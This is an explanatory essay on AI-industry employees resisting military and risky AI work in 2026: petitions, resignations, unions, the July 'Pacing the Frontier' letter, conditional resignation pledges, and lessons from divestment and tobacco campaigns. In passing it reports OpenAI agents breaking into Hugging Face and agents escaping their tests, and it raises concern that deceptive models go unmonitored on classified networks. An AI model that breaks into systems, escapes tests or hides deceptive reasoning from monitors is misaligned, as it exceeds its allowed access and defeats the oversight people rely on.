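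Turner posted a message in an internal channel, and over 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He approached the people who had reacted, and within a day or two about 250 colleagues had signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits. He also persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief in support of Anthropic. He used his holiday to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules so that Dean would have something specific to demand. These required human control over each use of force and prohibited AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation.

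Dean had lunch with Turner in March but did not take up his suggestion to lead a review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but as far as Turner knows, they never did.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a contract anyway, and Turner resigned. The contract lets the government use Google's AI for any lawful purpose and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It says that the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto.

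His theory remains largely untested, because it depended on Dean threatening to leave. Turner infers that Dean never made that threat, since the contract contains no binding limits, but Dean could have made it and failed to win them. Dean left in August to start a company. He said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues, which suggests Dean had real leverage. But nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon, and Google is a founding investor in the new company, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

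Turner may have delayed the deal. He had recruited nearly half of the DeepMind employees who signed the legal brief. He cites a *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated over Google because of the 2018 protests, and that the brief added to their worries.

More people left over military work. René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security, announced in June that he was resigning because, as a pacifist, he would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In October the BBC reported that Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned from DeepMind and that others were leaving (quoted at length in Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). One current employee told the BBC that many motivated people could leave, but that people early in their careers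 could replace them.

Liguori had first staged a one-person strike, using sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the April deal (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She objected to current military uses, not to a future AI takeover. Turner thinks the two concerns are connected, because developers try to catch deceptive models by monitoring their reasoning, and he expects that nobody with the right training will do this on a classified military network.

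### Why did Google give way in 2018 but not in 2026?

Google had much more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018. It had risked only one small contract and some future business in 2018, but by 2026 the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

Google could also say that other companies were doing the same. The Pentagon named eight companies in its agreements of 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, the military would still have had a capable model, although Turner thinks an early refusal might have encouraged OpenAI to join Google and Anthropic in refusing.

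Employees were also in a weaker position than before. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes a former employee who resigned over Maven and attributes this to layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI. She says Google learned from Maven and shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. Google also never clearly told its staff about the new deal, so some had not heard of the letter against it. In 2024, it had fired dozens of people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

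The protest was also smaller. The letter to Pichai eventually gathered around 1,000 signatures, about 0.5% of a workforce of roughly 190,000, compared with about 4% for the Maven letter. Nearly 200 DeepMind staff had already signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, as TIME reported, but Google kept the contracts.

These explanations are hard to separate, but OpenAI is a partial comparison. It was dealing with the same Pentagon and the same rivals when it signed its own deal in February. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms seemed weaker than OpenAI's, so some concessions were possible despite government pressure. OpenAI faced far more publicity than Google, and its customers could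 leave by cancelling a subscription. The concession was modest, though, because OpenAI still accepted "all lawful use".

In May, Google DeepMind staff in London began forming what would be the first union at a leading AI developer, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. A union would last longer than a petition and continue after its founders left, which matters when so many objectors resign.

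Resignations over ethics can also be hard to tell apart from resignations for other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that people were leaving DeepMind because of burnout, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in rivals before those companies went public. A manager who sees a star employee leave for Anthropic may conclude that Google should pay more rather than refuse military work.

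### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

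An early version listed 1,171 signers, and the software developer Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

The letter asked for the means to slow down later, without threatening to withhold work or asking the signers' employers to slow down now. That made it easy to sign, which helps explain why a chief executive and his employees signed the same text. It also let OpenAI and Anthropic welcome the letter without having to change anything. Both responded warmly within a day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

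Still, the letter showed researchers where their colleagues at other companies stood, which a boycott might not have done. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival, signed because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. A worried researcher who might have assumed that colleagues elsewhere wanted to race now knew that more than 1,000 of them wanted the option of slowing down, and that they knew this about one another.

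The letter may have made Amodei's September proposal and Anthropic's November training delay easier, but its influence cannot be separated from that of the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed many of the same people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack had already led Altman to talk about pacing AI.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

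People who are willing to refuse together may each keep working because they fear being the only one to stop. Suppose ten specialists run model training at an AI developer, and the company will accept outside safety checks only if at least six of them resign. Each specialist values the checks at $500,000 and would lose $200,000 by resigning. If six resign, each of them is $300,000 better off, but someone who resigns alone loses $200,000 without getting the checks.

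A conditional pledge removes that fear. Each specialist promises in writing to resign on 1 March, but only if at least six have signed by then. A lawyer or another trusted outsider could keep the names secret until six have signed, so that the company cannot punish the first to sign.

The pledge costs even less if the signers announce it before they act on it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the company gives in before the deadline, and that otherwise the six resign and achieve nothing. Signing then has an expected cost of 20% × $200,000 = $40,000 and an expected benefit of 80% × $500,000 = $400,000.

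Each specialist would still like to be one of the four who get the safety checks without risking their jobs. The organisers also have to guess how many resignations would be enough. And the company can try to buy people off, which is Turner's stated reason for relying on Dean alone. He thought that if several senior people had threatened to leave, Google could have offered some of them $15 million each to stay, and the rest would have lost confidence in one another. In the example, a pledge with exactly six signers collapses if one accepts a bonus, so it would be safer to require eight.

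People may also break their promise. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in February 2016, and signers then had five years to move. By 2022 only about 6,200 people had done so. Moving to another state is harder than changing jobs, at least for a sought-after AI researcher. But if the same share of signers, 31%, resigned, six resignations would require about 19 signatures, and the example has only ten specialists.

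OpenAI's staff used an informal version in 2023. They wrote only that they might leave, but everyone could see the number of signatures grow, and Microsoft's offer of jobs protected them if the threat failed.

Employees of Google and OpenAI also tried to reassure each other in early 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies. Nearly 900 signed a letter urging their leaders not to let AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing, according to Fortune (2026), and the total later approached 1,000. The signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). But they did not say what they would do if their leaders ignored them, and both companies signed deals with the Pentagon.

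Developers themselves could make conditional pledges, for example to pause training if all their main rivals do. These pledges would be harder to check than a resignation, because a company can train a model in secret. That is one reason to want the tools that the July letter requested.

### Does refusal work mainly through stigma and politics?

Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury argued in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013) that divestment harms companies mainly through stigma, and they expected its direct effect on share prices to be small. But almost every campaign they reviewed, including those against tobacco and apartheid, had led to laws restricting the companies involved.

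People who give something up by refusing show that they mean what they say, which is partly why Jacob Coxon's resignation got more attention than most open letters. Such refusals lead others to see the work as shameful, or at least open to debate, and politicians find that restricting it wins votes. Refusal that leads to a law is attractive mainly because the law also binds whoever would have replaced the people who refused.

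The South African case fits this argument well, since Congress acted even though share prices hardly moved. But campaigns tend to form against targets that are already becoming unpopular, and some of the laws would probably have passed without divestment. Ansar and his colleagues also looked at well-known campaigns, and a boycott that stigmatised nobody is much less likely to become well known.

Critics reply that stigma drives away people who might have helped. Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals and agreed with much of the boycott organisers' case. But the organisers annoyed him, and in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues who wanted SDI funding.

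Many people in AI are potential allies of this kind, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and those who signed the July letter. If campaigners treat everyone who works for a developer as a villain, these allies may stop speaking up, and fewer cautious people will apply for safety jobs. The July letter could hardly have attracted Amodei if it had called his company reckless.

Research on whether disruptive protest helps a movement is mixed. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in experiments that extreme tactics, such as blocking roads, made people less supportive of a movement. But Markus Ostarek and colleagues found in surveys of the British public that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% after Just Stop Oil, a more radical climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. Quitting a job, whether quietly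 or with an explanation, annoys people far less than blocking a motorway, so most refusals probably carry little risk of a backlash. The risk is greater when campaigners shame individual colleagues.

It therefore seems wiser to stigmatise specific conduct, such as training a more powerful model while agents are escaping from their tests. Hubinger could agree with that criticism and keep his job. This approach won't satisfy people who think any work for a developer makes a person complicit. They may be right about the ethics, but criticising specific conduct keeps more insiders on their side.

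Another objection is that AI is too profitable for companies to be shamed into giving it up. Google could drop Maven because it hardly needed the money, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot drop AI. Investors lined up to buy Anthropic's shares two months after Coxon's warning, and several of the researchers who left DeepMind this year went to work for its rivals.

Scientists have found it easier to pause research when little money was at stake. In 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg, asked biologists around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers apparently complied until a conference at Asilomar, in California, recommended safety rules in February 1975. Few laboratories could do the work, nobody was yet selling products based on it, and the request came from leaders of the field.

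Tobacco is a better comparison for a profitable industry. Decades of stigma did not persuade cigarette companies to stop selling cigarettes, but they helped bring about taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws, and the share of US adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% by 2022. So an industry can be too profitable to shame into stopping and still lose political battles, though it can delay those losses for decades. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009, 45 years after the surgeon general's report that smoking causes lung cancer. Many people who fear an AI takeover expect to have only a few years to prevent it, so a similar delay in regulating AI would be too long for them.
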